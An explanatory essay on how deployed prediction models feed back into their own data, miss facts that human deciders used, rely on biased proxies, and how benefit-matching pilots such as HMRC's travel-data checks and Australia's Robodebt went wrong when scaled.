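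The records of the lender that predicts 20% do not reveal this better choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a developer can confirm that a model is stable using that model's own data, but can confirm that it is optimal only by knowing what data every other model would produce. Retraining cannot supply that knowledge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) says that a developer has to anticipate a model's effects, because retraining until nothing changes leads only to stability.

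### When retraining settles down

The lender begins by predicting 10% and retrains after each round of loans. The next table shows its predictions for three strengths of feedback. A negative ε means the prediction is self-defeating, perhaps because the lender offers advice to borrowers it thinks are at risk.

| Retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
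| 1 | 15% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 36.4% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 53.7% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 19.4% | 74.4% | 6.9% |
| In the long run | 20% | runs away | 6.7% |

With ε = 1.2, the prediction passes 99% at the fifth retraining and stops only because no more than 100% of borrowers can default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have these meanings:

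- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the points of one set to turn it into the other.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. When γ is large, a change in the data moves the best model only a little.
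- β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When β is large, small changes in the data pull hard on the model.

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance halves each time, as in the first column of the table. The theorem doesn't depend on the sign of the effect, so it also covers the third column.

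The runaway case also shows that an "optimal" model need not be good for people. With ε = 1.2, the optimal model predicts that everyone will default. The lender then charges so much that everyone does, and the model is never wrong. A real lender wants profit and would stop long before this, but a developer whose only goal was low error would have no reason to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can lower its error: *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, and *steering*, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict.

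### How wider use strengthens the feedback

In these examples ε is fixed, but in practice it depends on how widely the system is used. Suppose a company trains a credit score on the files of all borrowers in a country, but only some lenders use it. Borrowers from those lenders default at a rate of 10 + 1.2θ. The other lenders always charge the lowest interest rate, so 10% of their borrowers default. If the score covers a share *s* of all loans, the default rate in the company's data is 10 + 1.2*s*θ, so the sensitivity ε is 1.2*s*.

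| Share of loans that use the score | Sensitivity | Predicted default rate after repeated retraining | Default rate of borrowers with scored loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 10.6% | 22.8% |
| 25% | 0.30 | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 25% | 40% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 62.5% | 85% |
| 100% | 1.20 | 100% | 100% |

Part of this harm exists at any scale. A single lender that believed the original estimate of 10% would charge enough to push its own borrowers' default rate to 22%. Retraining adds less than one percentage point to that rate when the score covers 5% of loans, but 18 points at 50% and 63 points at 70%. Only this increase depends on scale, and it would be the same whether one dominant lender or many small ones used the score.

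The effect can also create a difference in default rates between groups where none existed. Suppose two groups would both default at a rate of 10% at the lowest interest rate, but the second has smaller savings. Each percentage point of predicted risk leads to higher interest, which raises the actual default rate by 0.2 points in the first group and 0.6 points in the second. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual rates settle at 12.5% for the first group and 25% for the second, so anyone who checks the score will find it accurate for both.

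### When the feedback is strong

The condition ε < γ/β requires a model's influence to be weak and smooth. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". Many decisions depend on a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction near it can change the outcome completely. The hospital that treats patients above a predicted risk of 30% has no stable model, because patients with a prediction above 30% are treated and die at a rate of 20%, while those with a prediction of 30% or less go untreated and die at a rate of 50%.

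Their solution is to choose at random among several models. Suppose the hospital uses a model that predicts 31% on two days out of three and one that predicts 30% on the third. It then treats the patients on two days out of three, and over time 30% of them die, which is within a point of both predictions. Farina and Perdomo prove that such a stable mixture always exists for the usual convex losses, and that a developer can find one with few redeployments. The number of redeployments is roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of 1 divided by the permitted error. For a formula with 20 weights and a permitted error of 0.01, that is about 90, ignoring constant factors. With earlier methods, the number grew as a power of 1 divided by the error.

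This is a large theoretical gain, but 90 releases could take years at a company that updates its model a few dozen times a year. A model with millions of parameters would need far more releases. Stability also does not help the patients in the example. Treating all of them would cut deaths from 30% to 20%.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what retraining converges to if the developer penalises large predictions. Such penalties are common in machine learning, usually to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Here the penalty weakens the feedback from predictions to outcomes. If it halves each new estimate made by the lender with ε = 1.2, the prediction settles at 12.5% and the actual default rate at 25%. The model understates the risk by half, but borrowers are much better off than under the unpenalised model, which drives them all to default.

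The predictions still reflect what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. If the feedback is equally strong for everyone, a borrower with twice the underlying risk still gets twice the predicted risk. This does not hold when feedback differs between people, as it does for the two groups with different savings.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from only two retrainings. The runaway lender's prediction rose by 12 points and then by 14.4, so ε is 14.4 / 12, or 1.2. Any lender that kept its old models could try this, but the calculation assumes that nothing else changed between retrainings. Sampling error is another difficulty. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that an error in one model alters the data for the next, so uncertainty passes from round to round. In their experiments,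 ordinary confidence regions, meant to show the margin of error, contained the true stable model much less often than they should have.

### Loops that reduce a bias

Feedback can also correct mistakes. Pagan and colleagues classify loops by what the decision changes:

- In a sampling loop, it changes who takes part. People with foreign accents may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its developer then gets even fewer recordings of such accents.
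- In an individual loop, it changes the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions.
- In a feature loop, it changes the recorded facts about a person. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score.
- In an outcome loop, it changes the result, as in the examples of ECMO and interest rates.
- In a model loop, it changes which cases enter the training data, which is how selective labels arise.

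One decision can cause several of these effects at once. People may also respond strategically. For example, a student who wants to meet a college's admission rule can learn more or practise for the test, and practice may raise the student's score without adding to their knowledge.

Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users left if the platform did not recommend a certain item to them, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In the individual loop, recommendations pushed the two groups' interests further apart.

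The feature loop had the opposite effect. The platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As it updated its records with accurate new information about what users liked, the error almost disappeared. So a loop can remove a bias if decisions bring in accurate information about people without changing them. In the lender's loop, by contrast, a higher interest rate changes the borrower, and the new data then correctly describe the changed borrower.

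### Evidence from real deployments

Most of this work is theory and simulation. The theorems are sound, but they do not establish how large ε is for a particular lender or hospital. Vaid's team used real patients' records with simulated treatment decisions, and Gao's team tested its methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

Farina and Perdomo cite field studies in medicine, education and online search in which outcomes jump when a decision depends on a threshold. Such studies can establish that predictions change outcomes and by how much. But they measure only one step of the loop, from decision to outcome, while the claims about the loop settling or running away concern many rounds of retraining.

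Measuring this effect fully is difficult because a hospital or lender that adopts a model usually changes other things too, and its patients or customers also change. Developers of new models often face the same problem. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates people's risk of emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the fourth version, warns of performative effects because family doctors can already see the third version's scores and may act on them. If a doctor's help keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, that patient looks low-risk in the newer records. A score trained on those records could then wrongly suggest that the patient no longer needs the help.

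## What did the people take into account that the model leaves out?

An omitted variable is a fact or aim that matters to the right decision but is absent from the model's data or target. One example is the family doctors' help that may be missing from the data for the next SPARRA score. People who decide cases in person notice many such facts and weigh aims that aren't on any form. An institution that replaces these people with software usually keeps their records but loses what they didn't write down.

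### Facts that nobody recorded

Two men in Harris County, Texas, each faced a family assault charge of the same misdemeanour class. According to the hearing forms, one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and left a mark, and the other had punched his wife several times and hit their three-month-old child. The first man got a personal bond, which is release on a promise to return to court, and the second did not. The court's database has no field for how violent an assault was, so it shows the same charge for both.

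Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, describe this pair in a study of about 22,000 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, they computed every small decision tree that reproduced the rulings about as well as the best one did. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger. They then picked out the rulings that none of these trees predicted correctly. These made up about 18% of all cases, and between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and sorted the causes into three categories:

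- The form was wrong. On one, someone had ticked the boxes for two kinds of bond that exclude each other.
- The magistrate had information from outside the county. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere.
- The magistrate had learned details at the hearing, such as the violence of an assault.

We can't tell how the magistrate reasoned from a form with two boxes ticked, but the other two categories are omitted variables, meaning information that people took into account and the model doesn't have. A model trained on the county's data would count the missed court date against the man in custody just as it would against someone who had run away.

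Manchanda and colleagues conclude that these rulings stem more from gaps in the records than from arbitrariness. Their result of 100 cases out of 100 is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who knows the ruling and has the magistrate's notes can usually find a detail that seems to account for it. Reading a similar sample of rulings that the trees did predict would show whether such details are less common there.

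The researchers removed the 18% of rulings that depended on unrecorded facts, then tested how well a single small decision tree could describe each magistrate's remaining rulings. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of them. A developer who cleans the data this way and reports only the 85% figure will make the court look more rule-bound than it is, because that figure leaves out the removed rulings.

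### Aims missing from the target

A model can have every relevant fact and still be built for too narrow an aim. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of missing their trial, and one of them is the only carer of two children. A judge may release the carer and jail the other. A model that predicts only court attendance ranks them equally, and an evaluator who looks only at court attendance will see no reason for the judge's choice. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* and called it omitted payoff bias.

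Researchers trained a model on New York City bail cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. Comparing it with judges was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back, a problem called selective labels. The researchers relied on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and chance largely decides which judge gets which case. If lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80, the researchers start with the 90, whose later conduct is on record, and let the model choose the riskiest 10 to jail. They can then compare how often the remaining 80 missed court with how often the 80 released by strict judges did.

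In one simulation, using the model instead of judges to decide whom to jail reduced crime (which here includes missing court) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. These are estimates from old records, and no judge used the model.

To deal with omitted payoffs, Kleinberg's team checked whether the model achieved its gains by doing worse on other things a judge might care about, and found that it did not. The model's choices also led to fewer rearrests and less violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, recommend such checks and report that they were not yet standard practice.

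The method works only for aims that leave a record, and bail suits it unusually well. By law, bail judges are supposed to consider little besides flight risk and public safety, which is one reason so many researchers study bail. A sentencing judge may also weigh remorse, personal culpability and what the offender deserves. A prediction of reoffending covers only part of that decision, so the New York result doesn't show that a model would choose better sentences. It is even weaker evidence about housing vouchers, which serve a mix of aims.

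### Treatment that the model takes for granted

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, whose workings people cannot easily read. The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

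The pattern was real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues that made the case well known, explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than the average pneumonia patient, but without it they would have been at much higher risk. The model left out the hospitals' existing process for deciding care, which it was meant to change.

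Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die at home. These figures are invented, but they show why ordinary testing misses the error:

| Stage | Who decides on treatment | Predicted deaths per 1,000 asthma patients | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on old records | Doctors | 50 | 50 |
| Silent run beside the doctors | Doctors | 50 | 50 |
| Release | Model | 50 | 250 |

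Both tests compare the prediction with deaths under the old treatment, for which the prediction is correct. The error has no effect until the hospital acts on the prediction and sends the patients home. The deaths that followed would then contradict the model, unlike in the ECMO example, where they seemed to confirm it. An attentive hospital could therefore discover the mistake, but only after the extra deaths had begun.

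The researchers never tried the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler formula, because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. On one of the project's datasets, this choice lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77.

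Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 of the project's patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and it also contained the asthma pattern. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death too. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it.

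A readable model makes such a pattern easy to remove but doesn't show what number should replace it. Deleting the asthma term assumes that asthma makes no difference, when these patients' risk at home is higher than average. Caruana (2017) also notes that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, which helps explain their low death rate. If hospitals changed their treatment, these patients might keep that advantage but would lose the benefit of intensive care. The records don't separate the two effects, so an expert correcting the asthma risk has to estimate it from medical knowledge.

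*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) proposes showing clinicians which treatments a score assumes. A doctor who reads that a patient's risk is "5%, assuming intensive care" has a reason not to send the patient home. This helps only if a person reads the assumption, because a system that assigns beds automatically would use the 5% without the condition.

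### Cost in place of illness

A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help to people with complex health needs. Illness is hard to express as a single number, so one widely used product predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined an algorithm that scored patients by their predicted cost to select them for a care programme, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had poorer access to it. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the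 score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that threshold. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share to 46.5%. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A trial version that predicted a combination of illness and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

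A reviewer could find this fault only by obtaining a measure of illness that the product did not predict and comparing it across many patients with the same score. Checking predictions against bills would not have revealed it, because the bills came out as predicted, and neither would reviewing one patient's file. Doctors could use their own judgement about some patients, but the study found that they corrected only a small part of the bias.

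Arrests are a proxy for crime with the same weakness. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half the arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are. A minority resident and a white resident with two arrests each get the same score, although on average the minority resident has committed one of the offences and the white resident both. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest training the model on convictions or serious offences, where police have less discretion. Another possibility is to let the model use race, so that it can learn to give some arrests less weight, but discrimination law may forbid this.

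Ludwig and Mullainathan also criticise agencies that allocate social programmes by a person's risk of committing crime. The agency needs to predict how much the programme would help, and the person at highest risk may not be the one who would benefit most.

### What wide use removes

By the test in the first section, an omission is usually a fault in each decision. A pneumonia patient wrongly sent home is in danger even if the model never decides another case. Wide use adds to the harm by removing the people who were correcting the fault and the differences between offices that could have revealed it.

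In an invented example, an agency stops a benefit when a claimant misses an appointment without good reason. It handles 200,000 missed appointments a year. In 4,000 of them the claimant was in hospital, but the form has no field for this. The 60% of caseworkers who phone the claimant find out. Caseworkers decide 5% of ordinary cases wrongly, and new software cuts that to 2%.

| | Cases | Wrong decisions by caseworkers | Wrong decisions by software |
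|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 196,000 | 9,800 | 3,920 |
| Claimant was in hospital | 4,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| All cases | 200,000 | 11,400 | 7,920 |

The overall error rate falls from 5.7% to 4.0%, so the agency can truthfully report an improvement. But among claimants who were in hospital, wrong decisions rise from 40% to 100%. Asking for a second decision doesn't help them, because there is no longer another staff member who might make a phone call.

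If only one district adopts the software, its hospital patients lose benefits more often than those in other districts, and someone may ask why. Once every district uses it, there is no district left to compare with. The same is true of the asthma model. If one hospital in a hundred used it, a death rate of 25% among that hospital's asthma patients would stand out against 5% elsewhere. If all hundred adopted it together, doctors would have to notice the change over time and trace it to the software, perhaps while other things were also changing.

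The telephone call disappears without anyone having to decide to end it, because it was a habit, not a written step. In other cases an institution knowingly drops a check, as the UK tax authority did with an employment check when it expanded a programme.

A person who makes the final decision can still correct for what the model leaves out, but the model's recommendation may discourage them from doing so. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant offends. If that is right, going against the recommendation also becomes riskier for the judge, even when the judge has good information.

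### Is human discretion worth keeping?

People contribute errors to a decision as well as useful facts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write a model's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and past offences. They write a judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, ε), where *U* stands for informative facts that the model lacks, such as a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as the effects of fatigue or a defendant's manner. Automating the decision removes both *U* and ε, so it improves predictions if the noise reduced accuracy more than the extra facts increased it.

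There is plenty of noise. Ludwig and Mullainathan collect studies of it:

- In New York City, the release rates of the most lenient fifth of bail judges and the strictest fifth differed by nearly 25 percentage points.
- Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win.
- Immigration judges were 7% less likely to rule for the applicant when the temperature outside was 10 degrees higher.

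Discretion also allows prejudice to affect decisions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute about two-thirds of the gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants in New York City to racial discrimination.

In Harris County, the same magistrate ruled the same way in similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. The trees fitted to two of the magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases, and two magistrates granting them at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but that compares it with 50%, which is too simple. The low figure probably reflects large differences in how often individual magistrates grant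 such bonds. Either way, a defendant's chances depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether people improve on a model's advice. It examines 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where each judge saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, releasing 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detaining 12% of those recommended for release.

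A judge may override the software because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. On average, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The other 10% did better, but the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably, so a court could not simply let only those judges override.

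This is strong evidence against assuming that an override is wise, but it applies less well to a caseworker who has interviewed a family. The judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, without speaking to the defendant. Hearings lasted under five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Besides the score, the judges mostly had the rest of the report to go on, such as the defendant's address, details of the charges and warnings from court staff. In Harris County, by contrast, magistrates heard from both sides.

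Other studies have found mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that staff on a child-abuse hotline missed fewer serious cases by using other information along with the risk score. However, those staff were unsure which facts the model already had.

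Holstein's team then ran an experiment in which 664 people estimated house prices with the help of a model that lacked some facts about the houses. People with the model were more accurate than the model alone. Reminding participants of the missing facts changed how they used the model but did not make them more accurate overall. Less experienced participants did worse if they were told about the missing facts only during training.

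A score can also affect people's judgement differently from case to case. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, sometimes with a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%.

### Telling private information from noise

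Angelova and colleagues found a way to distinguish judges' use of extra information from their passing moods. They trained a second model to imitate each group of judges using only the recorded facts, so it follows their usual habits without either influence. Suppose a judge releases 800 people, and 120 of them miss court or are rearrested. If the imitation would also release 800 people, but 140 of them would miss court or be rearrested, the judge's departures from her usual habits reflect useful information. If the imitation's figure is 100, those departures are mostly noise. The better judges outperformed their imitation, and the weaker ones did worse than theirs. The calculation needs outcomes for people the judge detained, which statistical methods can only estimate.

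The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic factors as more important than the better judges did. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources.

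Those answers suggest testing the fact more directly, by recording it and seeing whether it improves predictions for new cases. If defendants with untreated addiction miss court more often than others with the same score, the judge who asked about addiction was using information. The out-of-state address may add nothing to the predictions, in which case the judge who relied on it learned nothing useful from it. A useful unrecorded fact should also lead different people to similar conclusions, whereas a football result affects only those who care about the team. The test doesn't apply to a judge's aims, because releasing a carer for the children's sake can be right even if it doesn't reduce missed court dates.

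Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that failures like these come from "shoddy construction" and are not inherent in machine learning. Developers choose the target, the data and how a recommendation reaches the judge, and they often choose badly because buyers cannot tell when they do and no regulator checks. A better design can include several aims, and an error in software is easier to find and correct than one in human psychology. Both economists worked on the New York bail study, and Mullainathan also worked on the health-cost study, in which a better target removed most of the bias.

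Their main example is a release tool that their own team helped build for New York City, introduced in November 2019. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%, using thresholds the city chose to avoid increasing missed court dates. Although these recommendations were almost equal, the judges' decisions produced a gap of three points in favour of white defendants.

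The argument is convincing for faults that someone has identified but weaker for those no one has found yet. The project found the asthma rule because it happened to test a readable method alongside the neural network, and outside researchers found the health-cost bias because they obtained records of illness. Holstein and colleagues point out that some knowledge is also hard to put into a field on a form without losing the context that made it useful. And if agencies have little incentive to buy well-built software, they will probably get poorly built software.

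Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. Judges in those courts therefore still make most of their own corrections, both good and bad. An agency that plans to automate fully can ask its caseworkers, while they still work there, which facts make them depart from the rules, and then test those facts against outcomes.

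## Why can a successful pilot fail when it is expanded?

A pilot tests a process together with the people who run it. If an institution has to change the staff, the checks or the letters to expand the process, the pilot's results no longer describe the process it is running. This happened in two government programmes, one in the United Kingdom and one in Australia, that compared benefit records with other official data.

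### Child benefit and flight records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must generally live in the UK, but once HMRC has approved a claim for a newborn, it may hear nothing more from the family until the child is 16. Some families move abroad and keep receiving the money. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) how HMRC looked for these families using travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

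The pilot ran from March to December 2024 and had four steps:

1. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants.
2. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.
3. Experienced HMRC staff looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. They dropped 527 people, or 12% of the matches, who evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC dropped another 79 for other reasons, for example because the claimant had died.
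4. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK.

HMRC found 61% of the 3,656 ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments, and that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent.

The other 39%, or 1,411 people, were eligible and lost their payments while they proved it. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 61% may include eligible people who never saw the letter or could not collect the documents.

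### What HMRC changed

The rollout began in August 2025. By the end of October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, using a process that differed from the pilot in three ways:

- HMRC moved the employment check from the start of an enquiry to the end. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff from tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The check takes judgement, because someone on a UK payroll may work abroad, and HMRC thought it too complicated for beginners.
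- Travellers to the European Economic Area, which covers most of Europe, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The pilot's form had 14. HMRC had not tested the longer one, and believes that most people in the rollout received it.
- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one. Nobody at HMRC had planned this. Staff noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched looked the same as before.

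Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. In July, a cross-government board gave final approval for wider data sharing after reviewing the pilot's results. HMRC had not told the board about the changes, which it regarded as internal and outside the board's remit. The evidence for the rollout therefore came from a process that HMRC had already decided to change.

The employment check had made up for known gaps in the travel data. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could look like someone who had left. The data covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. A family in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the land border, leaving a record of the departure but not the return. About 800 people in the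 rollout lived in Northern Ireland. PAYE records would have cleared many of the people affected by these gaps, but not the self-employed, whom PAYE does not cover.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and stopped each payment. But the remaining initial checks removed only 5% of the matches, so the matching largely determined who lost their payments.

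### How much of the harm was new?

The 61% from the pilot is a share of enquiries, after the employment check had removed some people. To compare the two stages fairly, the auditors counted those people too:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
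| Found eligible on other evidence | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The share found ineligible fell from 54% to 38%. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once problems had appeared, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. That change may have let some ineligible people through, and the pilot may have found some eligible people ineligible because they lacked paperwork. Searching five years of travel may also have produced weaker matches. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, so the fall doesn't measure how much worse the matching became.

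The harm to eligible people is easier to divide. In the rollout, 14,156 of them lost payments for a time, or 59% of all the matches. (The National Audit Office's press summary gives the figure as "over 8000", which seems to leave out the people cleared by the employment check.) At the pilot's rate of 34%, the number would have been about 8,000. So more than half of the harm repeated a fault that the pilot already had, which was to stop the money before asking any questions. The other 6,100 or so cases came from what changed between the two stages, mainly the missing check.

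Skilled checks are easy to lose in this way because each additional case requires another check. The pilot had about 100 matches a week, which would occupy one person if each check took 20 minutes (an invented figure). At its busiest, the rollout opened 5,240 enquiries in a week, which would need 50 people with the same experience. The temporary staff could send letters at that rate but could not yet judge payroll records.

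HMRC could have used a simpler version of the check from the first day. It trained the new staff in this version in late October, and by mid-November they had used it to restore 5,327 people's payments. The simpler version gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, so it may have cleared some who were ineligible.

### When new cases outrun the replies

Claimants had a month to send their evidence, so for the first month an agency learns little about whom it has wrongly suspended. How many people it suspends in that time depends on its pace:

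| Stage | New enquiries a week | Enquiries opened in four weeks at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, on average | 85 | 340 |
| First rollout, August 2025 | about 300 | 1,200 |
| First rollout, late October 2025 | 5,240 | 21,000 |
| Second rollout, March 2026 | 50 | 200 |

HMRC sped up the rollout in mid-September and noticed the problem in mid-October, about ten weeks after the rollout began. In the two weeks from 13 October, while staff were realising that something was wrong, it opened 9,839 enquiries, about two-fifths of the total. It stopped at the end of October.

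The first sign was a rise in telephone calls relative to open enquiries, from less than 10% in most weeks up to late September to 12% or more from early October. HMRC had no targets for claimants' experience and mostly tracked how many claims it had found ineligible and how much money it had saved. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, which it offered as a sign that the effect on claimants had been limited. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of this, because people busy collecting bank statements to get their money back may not also complain.

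HMRC had foreseen that it would suspend payments to some eligible people. In an equality assessment written before the rollout, it noted that women, minority ethnic groups and non-UK nationals are over-represented among child benefit claimants. It estimated that the programme would affect less than 1% of eligible recipients, who would face a "small additional administrational burden". It judged this better than asking every family to reconfirm its claim from time to time.

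But 1% of 6.9 million families is 69,000. A suspension cost a family with two children about £45 a week at 2026–27 rates. The parents also had to find travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the school and a medical record. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some families waited for months.

The second rollout began in March 2026. HMRC now gives people a month to reply before it stops any payment, and another month before it makes a final decision. It again checks employment at the start, and it has added ferry and rail journeys to the data and removed Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. The new form has 15 questions, and claimants no longer need letters from schools or doctors. HMRC first limited new enquiries to 50 a week, with a separate team checking every case, and raised the limit to 100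 in late April.

HMRC's savings forecast depends on opening enquiries much faster than 100 a week. It expected to save £366 million over five years by finding about 75,000 ineligible claims. At 100 enquiries a week and the pilot's success rate, it would find about 16,000 in that time. HMRC plans to speed up as experienced officers join, and says total savings should remain broadly the same. It has not yet published new estimates of what the more careful process costs.

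HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The auditors concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways to find fraud and error but control the risks better. That seems right, since the savings came from ineligible claims, and the employment check would have left most of those in the programme. Leaving the check out saved staff time at the start, but HMRC then had to answer more than 22,500 calls.

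### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, had for years compared the earnings people reported with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. This turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but the department had the resources to investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government agencies. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to say exactly what it had paid and when.

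The scheme that became known as Robodebt began with trials in 2015 and was meant to deal with all the discrepancies. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined how it worked, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the software divided the income their employer had reported evenly among the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. It recorded an overpayment wherever this average was higher than the benefit rules allowed.

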